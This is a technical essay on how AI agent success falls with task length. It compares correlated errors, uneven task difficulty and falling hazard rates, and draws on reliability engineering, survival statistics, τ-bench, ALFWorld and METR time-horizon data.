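The engineering formulas treat the parts of a group as interchangeable, so when a given number of parts fail together, every set of that size is equally likely. Lagos and Ávila (2026) state this assumption in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, which covers the binomial failure rate and lethal-shock models. The assumption is reasonable for three identical pumps but much less so for the steps of an AI task, where one awkward position can fail every time while its neighbours almost never do. It also doesn't hold for a vote among a strong model and two weak ones, as in the chemical system, or for samples from prompts of different difficulty. Pooling ten samples from a clear prompt with ten from an ambiguous one makes the difference in difficulty look like a shared cause.

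Even among machines, a fraction measured in one setting may not apply in another. Stott and colleagues question using nuclear figures for spacecraft. Those figures combine plants with different designs, procedures and testing schemes, and when failures happened close together, analysts had to judge whether they had a common cause. AI systems vary at least as much. *The Six Sigma Agent* reports a correlation of 0.08 between model families, but Kohli found 0.39. For samples from a single model, *The Six Sigma Agent* reports 0.4, while Chen measured 0.80.

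The format of a question can affect joint failures as much as its subject does. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right. When the answer choices were removed, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. Lucky guesses probably hide many joint failures on multiple-choice tests, so a common-cause fraction measured on one would be too low for an agent that has to write its own answers.

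Recording the causes of failures is one way to make the numbers more portable. Ma and colleagues recommend a version of the alpha-factor model that calculates a separate factor for each route by which a failure can spread, such as shared maintenance. Each route contributes the share of failures that could have spread along it, multiplied by the share of those that did. For three AI models, the routes might be a common prompt, a common source document and overlapping training data. If 30% of failures could have spread through the prompt, and 20% of those made all three models fail, the prompt adds 0.06 to α₃. Rewriting the prompt separately for each model should then remove that 0.06 and leave the rest of α₃. Nuclear analysts are still working on such methods, and Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examine one in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*. But each route needs its own failure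 data. At an error rate of 5% and a common-cause fraction of 0.1, a test of 1,000 questions yields only about five shared failures to divide among the routes.

The common-cause fraction can also change as models improve. Suppose better training lowers the error rate per vote from 5% to 1%, but ambiguous prompts still make every vote wrong on 0.5% of steps. The fraction then rises from 0.1 to 0.5. With a single vote per step, the model would complete 37% of 100-step tasks instead of 0.6%, but the most it could complete with voting would still be 61%.

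## Can correlated errors be told apart from uneven difficulty in success data?

Success rates at different task lengths can't show whether errors cluster within runs or some tasks are harder than others. Both make success fall more gradually with length than the independent-step model predicts, and they can produce the same curve. To separate them, researchers need other data, such as repeated runs of the same task, records of which steps went wrong, or experiments that change something during a run.

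### One curve, three explanations

Suppose each task has a constant hazard rate, h, but the rate differs from task to task. An agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−ht). If the rates follow a *gamma distribution* (a flexible family of curves for positive quantities) with shape a and rate b, and don't depend on task length, then the average success rate is

S(t) = (b / (b + t))ᵃ.

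Suppose instead all tasks are equally hard and every run becomes safer as it goes on, with a hazard of a/(b + t) after time t. The total hazard up to time t is a × ln((b + t)/b). The chance of getting that far is e to the power of minus that total, which is again (b/(b + t))ᵃ. No amount of data on success by length could distinguish these two cases.

The same curve appears if tasks are equally hard but runs differ. For example, an agent that sometimes misreads its instructions has a high hazard in some runs and a low one in others. If these hazards follow the same gamma distribution as the task hazards in the first case, the average over runs equals the average over tasks.

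With a = 1 and b = 60 minutes, success is 50% at one hour, 25% at three hours and 10% at nine hours. A constant hazard shared by all tasks and runs, with the same 50% success at one hour, would give 0.2% at nine hours. The curve therefore rules out the independent-step model, but it doesn't rule out any of the three explanations.

The gamma distribution only simplifies the formula; for any mixture of constant hazards, a set of identical tasks could have a hazard that falls in the same way as the pooled one. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, show that, in general, the pooled hazard changes at the average rate at which the individual hazards change, minus the variance of the hazards among those still surviving. If every individual hazard is constant, the pooled hazard can only fall or stay level, so a rising pooled hazard would rule out a mixture of constant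 hazards, unless longer tasks are also harder per minute.

### Frailty and state dependence

The statistician Frank Proschan analysed this problem in 1963, using failure records for the air-conditioning systems of Boeing 720s. In the pooled records, the hazard fell with time since the last failure, as if the equipment improved with use. The records for each aircraft were consistent with a constant hazard, but that hazard differed between aircraft. Proschan proved that a mixture of different constant hazards has a falling hazard.

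Demographers call such hidden differences in risk *frailty*. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, showed that standard methods, which ignore frailty, underestimate how fast individuals age. The frailest people die first, and the increasing robustness of the survivors hides part of the rise in each person's risk. Similarly, a constant pooled hazard for an AI agent could hide a hazard that rises during every run.

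Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This can happen even if none of them is reforming, because those at high risk reoffend and leave the group first, like the bad runs in the earlier mixture of good and bad runs. Vaupel and Yashin also calculate a case in which the hazard rises steadily for 95% of a group and the others are immune. The pooled hazard rises and then falls, although no individual's hazard ever declines.

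Economists met a related problem when studying why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. Unemployment may itself damage a person's prospects, which is *state dependence*, or the people who lose their jobs may have had worse prospects all along, which is *heterogeneity*. For AI agents, self-conditioning is a form of state dependence, while differences between tasks or runs are heterogeneity. If an analysis ignores heterogeneity, the heterogeneity will look like state dependence.

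### Repeated runs of the same task

Repeated runs can show whether tasks differ in difficulty. In the gamma example, the success rates on one-hour tasks vary evenly between 0% and 100% if tasks differ, whereas every task has a success rate of 50% under the other two explanations. A single run of each task gives the same average in all three cases, but several runs do not:

| One-hour tasks | Tasks differ | Runs differ | Hazard falls during each run |
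|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two runs both succeed | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| All eight runs succeed | 11% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds | 89% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| A second run succeeds after a first fails | 33% | 50% | 50% |

If tasks differ but each has a constant hazard, the chance that k runs at the same task of length t all succeed equals the average success rate on tasks of length kt, because in both cases the agent has to go a total time of kt without failing at the same hazard. Eight runs at a one-hour task would therefore all succeed 11% of the time, as often as one run at an eight-hour task. Researchers can use this to check the explanation, provided that difficulty per hour doesn't depend on task length.

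*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this kind for AI agents. In the benchmark, an agent deals with a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, using software tools and following company rules. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the one correct state and gives the customer the required information. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If c of n runs of a task succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 62%.

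GPT-4o solved about 61% of the 115 retail tasks on a single try, but only about 25% on all eight tries. If every task had the same success rate and the runs were independent, it would have solved only about 2% (0.61⁸) on all eight. Because the actual figure is much higher, some tasks must be much easier for GPT-4o than others.

The *beta-binomial model* describes this spread with two numbers. It assumes that each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and that runs of the same task are independent. One number is the average success rate, m. The other is the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task:

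ρ = (chance that two runs both succeed − m²) / (m(1 − m)).

It is 0 when all tasks have the same success rate, and 1 when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. *A Beta-Logistic Model for the Analysis of Sequential Labor Force Participation* (Heckman and Willis, 1975) applied a related model to married women's employment over time. The AI evaluation organisation METR has used a beta-binomial fit for agents.

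A beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.42 matches both of GPT-4o's results. But so does a model in which GPT-4o always solves a quarter of the tasks and solves each of the others 48% of the time:

| Outcome | Same rate for every task | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.42 | Two groups of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Two runs both succeed | 37% | 47% | 42% |
| Four runs all succeed | 14% | 35% | 29% |
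| Eight runs all succeed | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| Eight runs all fail | 0.05% | 9% | 0.4% |

In the model with two groups, ρ is only 0.21. Researchers can thus tell from the average and the success rate on all eight runs that tasks differ, but not how. To find out how, they need the number of successes on each task, or at least the rates for two and four runs.

More recent agents also perform very unevenly across tasks. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, the best of 11 models, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of runs, with three runs per task. It succeeded at least once on 87.6% of tasks and every time on 58.8%. These figures imply that it succeeded twice on 16% of tasks, once on 13% and never on 12%, which gives ρ = 0.50. *E-Bench* treats the gap of 29 percentage points between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time as a sign of unreliability. If all the tasks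 had been equally hard, the same average would have produced a gap of 58 points.

The beta-binomial model also fits the Toolathlon data that Lee used to study deviations from the usual choice of tools. The 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs had an average success rate of 24%:

| Successes in three runs | Observed share of pairs | Same rate for every pair | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
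| 0 | 65.0% | 44.5% | 64.6% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 12.8% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.3% | 12.9% |

If all pairs had the same success rate, about 54% would have had both successes and failures, but only 22.5% did. The spread in success rates reflects differences between the 22 models as well as between tasks, so it doesn't measure task difficulty alone.

The intraclass correlation also depends on how the runs were set up. If a model always chooses its most probable next word, repeated runs may be almost identical, and ρ will be close to 1 even for tasks that a slight rewording would make easy. A service outage that disrupts all runs of one task would have a similar effect.

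Recording when each run fails provides more information than recording only whether it fails. Honoré (1993), in *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells*, studied data with several durations for each person, such as periods of unemployment. He proved that researchers can then separate differences between people from changes in the hazard over time under weaker assumptions than with one duration per person. The basic result assumes that one duration doesn't affect the next, which is reasonable for agent runs that start afresh. Even with repeated runs, researchers still can't distinguish a hazard that falls within every run from a shared cause that varies between runs, because runs of the same task are independent of each other in both cases.

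### Comparing models

If one model fails a task every time, the task may be hard for any model, or this model may have a particular weakness. Running several models several times on each task helps separate these explanations. Suppose the models have the same average success rate, and the outcomes of two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5 when both runs use the same model and 0.3 when they use different models. Difficulty shared by the models then accounts for 0.3 of the correlation, and the remaining 0.2 reflects strengths and weaknesses of particular models.

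A task can be hard for every model for reasons other than the work itself. Its instructions may be ambiguous, its answer key may be wrong, or the models may have picked up the same misconception from similar training data. Yao and colleagues tried to remove ambiguous instructions by running GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and checking every task with a low or zero success rate.

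### Looking inside the runs

Pass rates only show whether runs succeeded. A task with a 50% success rate may contain one step that fails half the time, or 100 steps with small, independent chances of failure. Half the runs may also begin with a misunderstanding that ruins them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench partly because its long conversations let researchers measure how errors accumulate. Measuring this requires judging each turn as well as the final result.

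If the same steps recur in every run, researchers can arrange the results in a grid with a row for each run and a column for each step. A hard step appears as a column with many errors. A shared cause appears as a few rows with errors in many different columns, while other rows have none. Suppose five of ten runs of a 20-step task fail. If all five first go wrong at step 12, that step is probably hard, because if first errors were equally likely at every step, the chance of all five falling on the same step would be 1 in 160,000. If the first errors are scattered and each failed run contains many more errors, a shared cause is more likely, although one mistake may also have led to the others.

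Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs and found that the original fault arose during execution in 34, during planning in 24, and while setting up the task in 13. Because the runs came from many different tasks, this variation could reflect either differences in which steps were hard or shared causes that act at different times. Telling these apart requires runs of the same task.

Sampling one step many times from a correct starting state, as Pushkin and Abbé did with Checkers Jumping, measures the step's difficulty without any influence from earlier errors. Planting errors in the history, as Sinha and colleagues did with running sums, measures the influence of earlier errors while the step stays the same. Researchers can also assemble tasks from steps chosen at random. Hard steps then fall together only by chance, so a correlation between errors must come from doing the steps in the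 same run.

| Design | What it can identify | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|
| One run per task, at several lengths | The length curve and the pooled hazard | Differences between tasks, differences between runs and a hazard that falls within each run |
| Repeated runs of each task | Differences between tasks for one model | Tasks hard for every model and one model's weaknesses; hard steps and shared causes |
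| Repeated runs by several models | Difficulty common to the models, and weaknesses of particular models | Real difficulty, faulty tasks and misconceptions shared by all the models |
| Repeated sampling of a step from a correct state | Hard steps | Nothing about how errors affect later steps |
| Repeated runs with every step judged | Errors that cluster within runs beyond what step difficulty explains | Shared causes and mistakes that cause further mistakes |
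| Tasks assembled from random steps | Dependence that comes from doing steps in one run | Shared causes and mistakes that cause further mistakes |
| Planted errors | The effect of errors in the context | How often natural errors have the same effect |

### How a correlation test can mislead

A simple test for dependence is to check whether an error is more likely after a wrong step than after a correct one. Suppose an agent completes 200 runs of 20 steps each, half on easy tasks with a 2% error rate per step and half on hard tasks with a 20% rate. All steps are independent, so no error influences another.

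The runs contain 3,800 pairs of neighbouring steps, and both steps are wrong in about 77 of them. An analyst who assumed a single error rate of 11% would expect 46. Errors follow 18.4% of wrong steps and 10.1% of correct ones. If the steps were independent and had the same error rate, a standard test would put the probability of such a result at less than one in a million. A wrong step here only indicates that the task is probably one of the hard ones, but the analyst might conclude that mistakes cause further mistakes.

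A better test shuffles the results. For each step of each task, the analyst exchanges the outcomes at random among the runs of that task. This preserves the difficulty of every step but breaks any link between steps in the same run. If the difference survives, uneven difficulty explains it. The table compares this example with three others, giving the expected difference in percentage points with many runs per task:

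| True situation | Next step | Ten steps later | Next step, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard tasks (2% and 20% errors) | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Every task has 15 easy steps, then 5 hard ones | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Good and bad runs of equally hard tasks | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Each mistake makes the next more likely | 8.3 | practically 0 | 0 |

Shuffling separates the first two situations, where difficulty is uneven, from the last two, where errors depend on each other. The effect ten steps later helps separate good and bad runs from mistakes that cause further mistakes. This second comparison is less conclusive because the effect of a temporary misunderstanding also fades.

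Shuffling also accounts for a hard stretch that occurs in every run, unlike subtracting each run's average error rate, as Lee did for deviations. But it requires step 7 of one run to correspond to step 7 of another, and in many agent tasks runs soon diverge.

### Measurements in a simulated household

Lin and colleagues used repeated runs to measure step dependence in ALFWorld. Two open models each attempted 134 household games about three or four times, with up to 50 steps per run. Qwen3.5-9B completed 51% of its 512 runs, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 32% of its 416. A planning program calculated how many steps remained to the goal. Under the main definition, a step was correct if it did not increase that number.

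The researchers measured the correlation between getting a step right and having made no mistake before it. They compared only runs of the same game, so differences in difficulty between games could not produce the result. The table also gives results for two other definitions of a correct step, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| A step is correct if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
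| Does not move away from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| Is an action the game allows | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| Moves closer to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

By the main definition, Lin and colleagues found a correlation for Qwen of 0.079 when they pooled all the games and 0.035 within games, so more than half of the apparent dependence disappeared when they held the game fixed. For Llama, the interval within games includes zero, but 96% of its steps were correct by this definition, which leaves few errors from which to estimate a correlation.

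The stricter definitions give clearer evidence that errors cluster within runs, but they can also count sensible steps as errors. For example, an agent searching several cupboards for an object may take many steps in a row that bring it no closer to the goal, even if the search is sensible. Lin and colleagues attribute the correlation within games to errors that propagate from step to step. But a misunderstanding at the start of a run would also produce this correlation, since the agent's interpretation can vary between runs of the same game.

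Under the main definition, multiplying Qwen's step accuracies predicts that 49% of runs would be free of errors after 20 steps, but 62% were. After 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the observed share 27%. Positively correlated errors would produce a gap in this direction, but these figures combine all the games, so uneven difficulty must account for part of the gap. The later steps also come mainly from hard games, because runs lasted 16 steps on average in the easiest type of game and 46 in the hardest.

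In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues removed uneven difficulty by design. They had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions, either in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each condition. For school mathematics problems in one conversation, the average correlation between errors was 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). The model answered all four correctly in 42% of these chains, compared with the 37% predicted from the step accuracies. The correlation was close to zero for mathematics problems in separate conversations and for trivia questions in either format. The one positive result is weak evidence, because even if no condition had any real correlation, at least one of four independent 95% intervals would exclude zero roughly one time in five.

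## How does the success of AI agents fall off with task length?

On the software tasks that researchers have studied most closely, AI agents succeed more often beyond their 50% time horizon than a constant hazard rate would predict. Agents may become less likely to fail as a run goes on, but long tasks can also differ from short ones in more than length. The data can't separate these explanations because they compare long tasks with short ones rather than later and earlier stages of the same run.

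### METR's data

Most of the evidence comes from METR's collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version that METR introduced in January 2026, which has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The tasks take a skilled person from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to make timed attempts, usually about four per task, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model typically attempts each task six or eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

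METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, then

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β is the slope. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds by 2^β. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, the average divisor on its original tasks was about 1.8. The curve comes from the statistics of school examinations, where it relates a student's ability to the difficulty of a question. It involves no assumption about how errors build up during a run.

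### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord's 2025 essay assumes that the hazard rate is constant. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves overall, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord compared the curves by eye and called for a formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first, 0.25, was close to the 0.32 that a constant hazard rate implies, given the noise in the data.

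People's success rates fell more slowly than an exponential curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. The essay gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct prediction is about 0.4%. The human results are therefore much further from a constant hazard than the essay suggests.

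Hamilton (2026) made the formal comparison in January, using a *Weibull curve*. This is the next simplest curve in survival analysis after the exponential:

success = e^(−(λt)^κ).

The number λ (lambda) sets the overall level of the hazard. The *shape parameter*, κ (kappa), determines how the hazard changes with length, because the hazard at length t is proportional to t^(κ−1). If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for machine parts that wear out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls. At κ = 0.6, each doubling of length lowers the hazard by 24%.

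Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but the shape showed no correlation with model size. The table compares the curves at lengths given as multiples of the 50% horizon:

| Length | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.9 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 | Logistic, β = 1 |
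|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 92% | 90% | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| Half | 71% | 69% | 63% | 58% | 67% |
| Twice | 25% | 27% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| Four times | 6% | 9% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 1% | 9% | 22% | 11% |

The column for κ = 0.37 agrees with the human success rate of just over 20% at 12 hours.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard probably falls. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but every model's shape parameter was also significantly below 1. This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the models attempted the same tasks, and anything unusual about those tasks could lower every model's shape parameter.

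Ord also describes the models' shapes as clustered around 0.6, the lower end of the range Hamilton gives for leading models. At eight times the 50% horizon, the success rate is 9% with a shape of 0.6 and only 1% with a shape of 0.9. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's estimated shape was similar to that of other models, because its exceptional 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon should mean a low, human-like shape. He suspects there is too little data on any single model.

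### Which curve fits best?

Hamilton's statistical test favoured the Weibull curve for seven models and the logistic curve for seven others. The curves are hard to tell apart because, as the table shows, the logistic curve with β = 1 and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 differ by at most about seven percentage points between one eighth of the horizon and eight times the horizon.

The choice of curve hardly affects whether the hazard falls. The hazard of the logistic curve at length t is β(1 − S)/t, where S is the success rate at that length. This falls at every length if β is 1 or less, and beyond some length if β is larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons correspond to a β of almost exactly 1, so METR's curve already implied a falling hazard for that model.

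In March 2026, METR compared its logistic curve with about a dozen alternatives, including the Weibull curve and several smoothing methods that assume no particular formula. For each AI model, it left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best, but most of the other logistic versions, the Weibull curve and one of the smoothing methods did about as well. METR didn't include the exponential curve, so this comparison doesn't directly test a constant hazard.

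Nguyen and Fithian confirmed with 26 models that a shared slope predicts better than separate slopes, on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. With a shared slope, progress moves the whole curve towards longer tasks and multiplies the horizon at every success rate by the same factor. A shared slope is consistent with Hamilton's finding that the curve's shape doesn't depend on model size, but its better predictions don't prove that the slopes are equal. With so few tasks, separate slopes can predict worse simply because each estimate is noisy, which is how METR interprets the result.

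Nguyen and Fithian then used the data to determine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on its length. They found that difficulty rises steadily with length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A flat stretch like this can also pull a fitted Weibull shape parameter below 1, because success barely falls over a range where a constant hazard would reduce it sharply.

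### Do agents settle in, or are some tasks just easier?

Hamilton interprets the low shape to mean that surviving the early part of a task is a sign of robustness, and that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. Agents might also become less likely to fail as they go, for example once they have found the right files and confirmed that their tools work.

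METR's data can't test this because they record whether a run failed but not when it failed. The fitted hazard comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, such as one-hour and two-hour tasks. It would describe the second hour of a run only if a two-hour task were a one-hour task followed by another hour of similar work.

The pooled hazard may instead fall because the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to the 2025 essay. Comparing curves can't rule this out, because a suitable mixture of constant hazards can exactly reproduce any Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1, and the logistic curve with β = 1 equals the gamma mixture with a = 1.

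Repeated attempts show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at a task would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

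The simplest kind of mixture doesn't fit either. If each task had a constant hazard, and the spread of hazards were the same at every length, six runs of a task at the model's horizon would all succeed as often as one run of a task six times as long. On a logistic curve with METR's average slope, that would be about 17% of the time, but GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks. The check is rough, since the tasks ranged from 90 minutes to 3 hours and GPT-5's own slope may differ from the average. Still, it suggests that longer tasks are also harder per minute, or that failure often has little to do with accumulated minutes, perhaps because the model either has or lacks an ability the task requires.

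Variation in task difficulty explains at least part of the fall in the hazard rate, and settling in may or may not explain some of the rest.

The gap between people and models is even harder to interpret. Hamilton suggests that people correct their errors better than models do. But the human curve combines people of different abilities, while each model has its own curve, and this extra variation would lower the human curve's shape parameter. METR also notes that many human attempts failed for reasons that don't apply to models.

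### The slope depends on the kind of task

If longer tasks always had more steps, success should fall with length in every field. METR fitted similar curves to other benchmarks and found that the slope varied widely. The slope was steeper on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, than on METR's own tasks, probably because its longer problems are also harder in other ways.

Video length had little effect on how accurately models answered questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video needs about as many reasoning steps as one about a short video. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which it knew the length of the relevant segments. Accuracy fell by less than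 one percentage point for each doubling of that length, and the result was also consistent with no fall.

Khanal and colleagues found similar differences between three kinds of office and software work. They split each task into three to six subtasks and gave partial credit for the ones an agent completed. The table shows the average scores of their ten models, by the time a person would need:

| Kind of task | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 2 hours or more |
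|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

One reason is that human time is a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes, since a script can convert a thousand rows as easily as ten. Document tasks that took a person 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25.

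Compounding errors alone can't explain the fall in partial credit on the software tasks from 0.90 to 0.44. In the independent-step model, the chance of getting every step right falls with length, but the average share of steps done correctly stays the same. So either the subtasks were longer or harder, or failing one subtask prevented agents from completing others.

Early failures are more direct evidence that the long tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks without completing a single subtask, compared with 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. If long tasks were just short tasks with more work added at the end, agents would complete the first subtask equally often in both. Khanal and colleagues instead take the rise as a sign of correlated errors.

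The share of tasks that the ten models completed in full fell from 76% to 60% and then 51% over the first three length groups, but it was 52% on the longest tasks. Llama 3.3 70B did at least 11 percentage points better on tasks of more than two hours than on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. A true survival curve can never rise, because surviving two hours requires surviving the first. Chance may explain part of the increase, but the obvious explanation is that some of the longest tasks suited the model better.

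### How measurement changes the curve

Several features of the data flatten the measured curve, and most of them would also make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

Models sometimes fail tasks that take a person only seconds. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so a few failures there make the whole fitted curve much shallower. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. In a January note, METR (2026) had described the reverse problem, in which a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon because the curve has only two parameters.

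Failures on trivial tasks also affect the Weibull shape. Suppose a model succeeds on half of two-hour tasks but fails 2% of one-minute tasks, perhaps because it sometimes gives its answer in the wrong format. With a constant hazard, it would fail only 0.6% of the one-minute tasks. A Weibull curve through both points has a shape of 0.74, even if the hazard is constant once the model has the format right.

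The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks that METR lists as eight hours long may take two or three hours. A model that completes them appears to succeed at long tasks, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length.

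To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to noise-free data. With a Weibull curve, this lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 11 hours to under 7 and raised its 80% horizon from 68 minutes to 74. These figures imply that the curve's shape parameter rises from about 0.50 to 0.66. Noise in the human times may therefore explain about a third of this model's departure from a constant hazard, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

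METR's time horizons also depend on its choice to base task lengths only on successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens the models' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which suggests that the trend over time is more reliable than any single horizon.

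Long tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none takes over 30 hours. By February, METR (2026) considered this collection nearly saturated. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, there is little data on where its success rate drops, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

With so few tasks, their subject matter can affect the curve as much as their length. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity or machine-learning problems, which developers were training their models to solve. In METR's March analysis, leaving out the 34 public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning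 tasks on which the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

### Step limits

A limit on the number of steps makes success fall more steeply with task length. A task that needs 150 steps is impossible with a limit of 100, however rarely the agent makes mistakes. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 200 web tasks, such as planning a trip across several sites. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 98% of the easy tasks, 72% of the medium ones and 11% of the hard ones, which generally need more steps. Errors alone don't explain this drop, because 39% of the runs had reached the limit, and doubling it to 200 raised the overall success rate from 44.5% to 76.5%.

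The agent was still productive in the later steps, meeting about as many of the task's requirements per step with the higher limit as with the lower one. Even at 200 steps, 14.5% of runs reached the limit, so some of the remaining failures may also have happened because the agent ran out of steps.

The higher step limit did not help every model. On 76 of the hard tasks, Opus 4.6 reached 64.5% with 200 steps, while the small open model Qwen-3.5-9B reached 1.3%, almost no better than with 100. Jang and colleagues could tell whether an agent was running out of steps or making fatal errors only by raising the limit and seeing whether the success rate changed.

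Limits on the length of runs may also have steepened the decline that Khanal and colleagues found in software tasks. They give the limit as 50 steps in one place and 70 in another, and expected the longest tasks to need up to about 60. They also stopped runs that used too many tokens or kept repeating the same action. METR's results are probably less affected, because METR gives models enough computing power for their performance to level off and checks whether they had enough tokens.

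### METR's position in late 2026

METR's assessment of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still uses time horizons, but its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

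The new tasks extend the range of lengths, but they may not follow the same curve. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty might not keep rising with length at the rate seen so far. It could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. If the longest tasks also depend most on judgement, success could fall sharply at long lengths even if agents are no more likely to fail late in a run than early on.

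## How much do these departures change a forecast?

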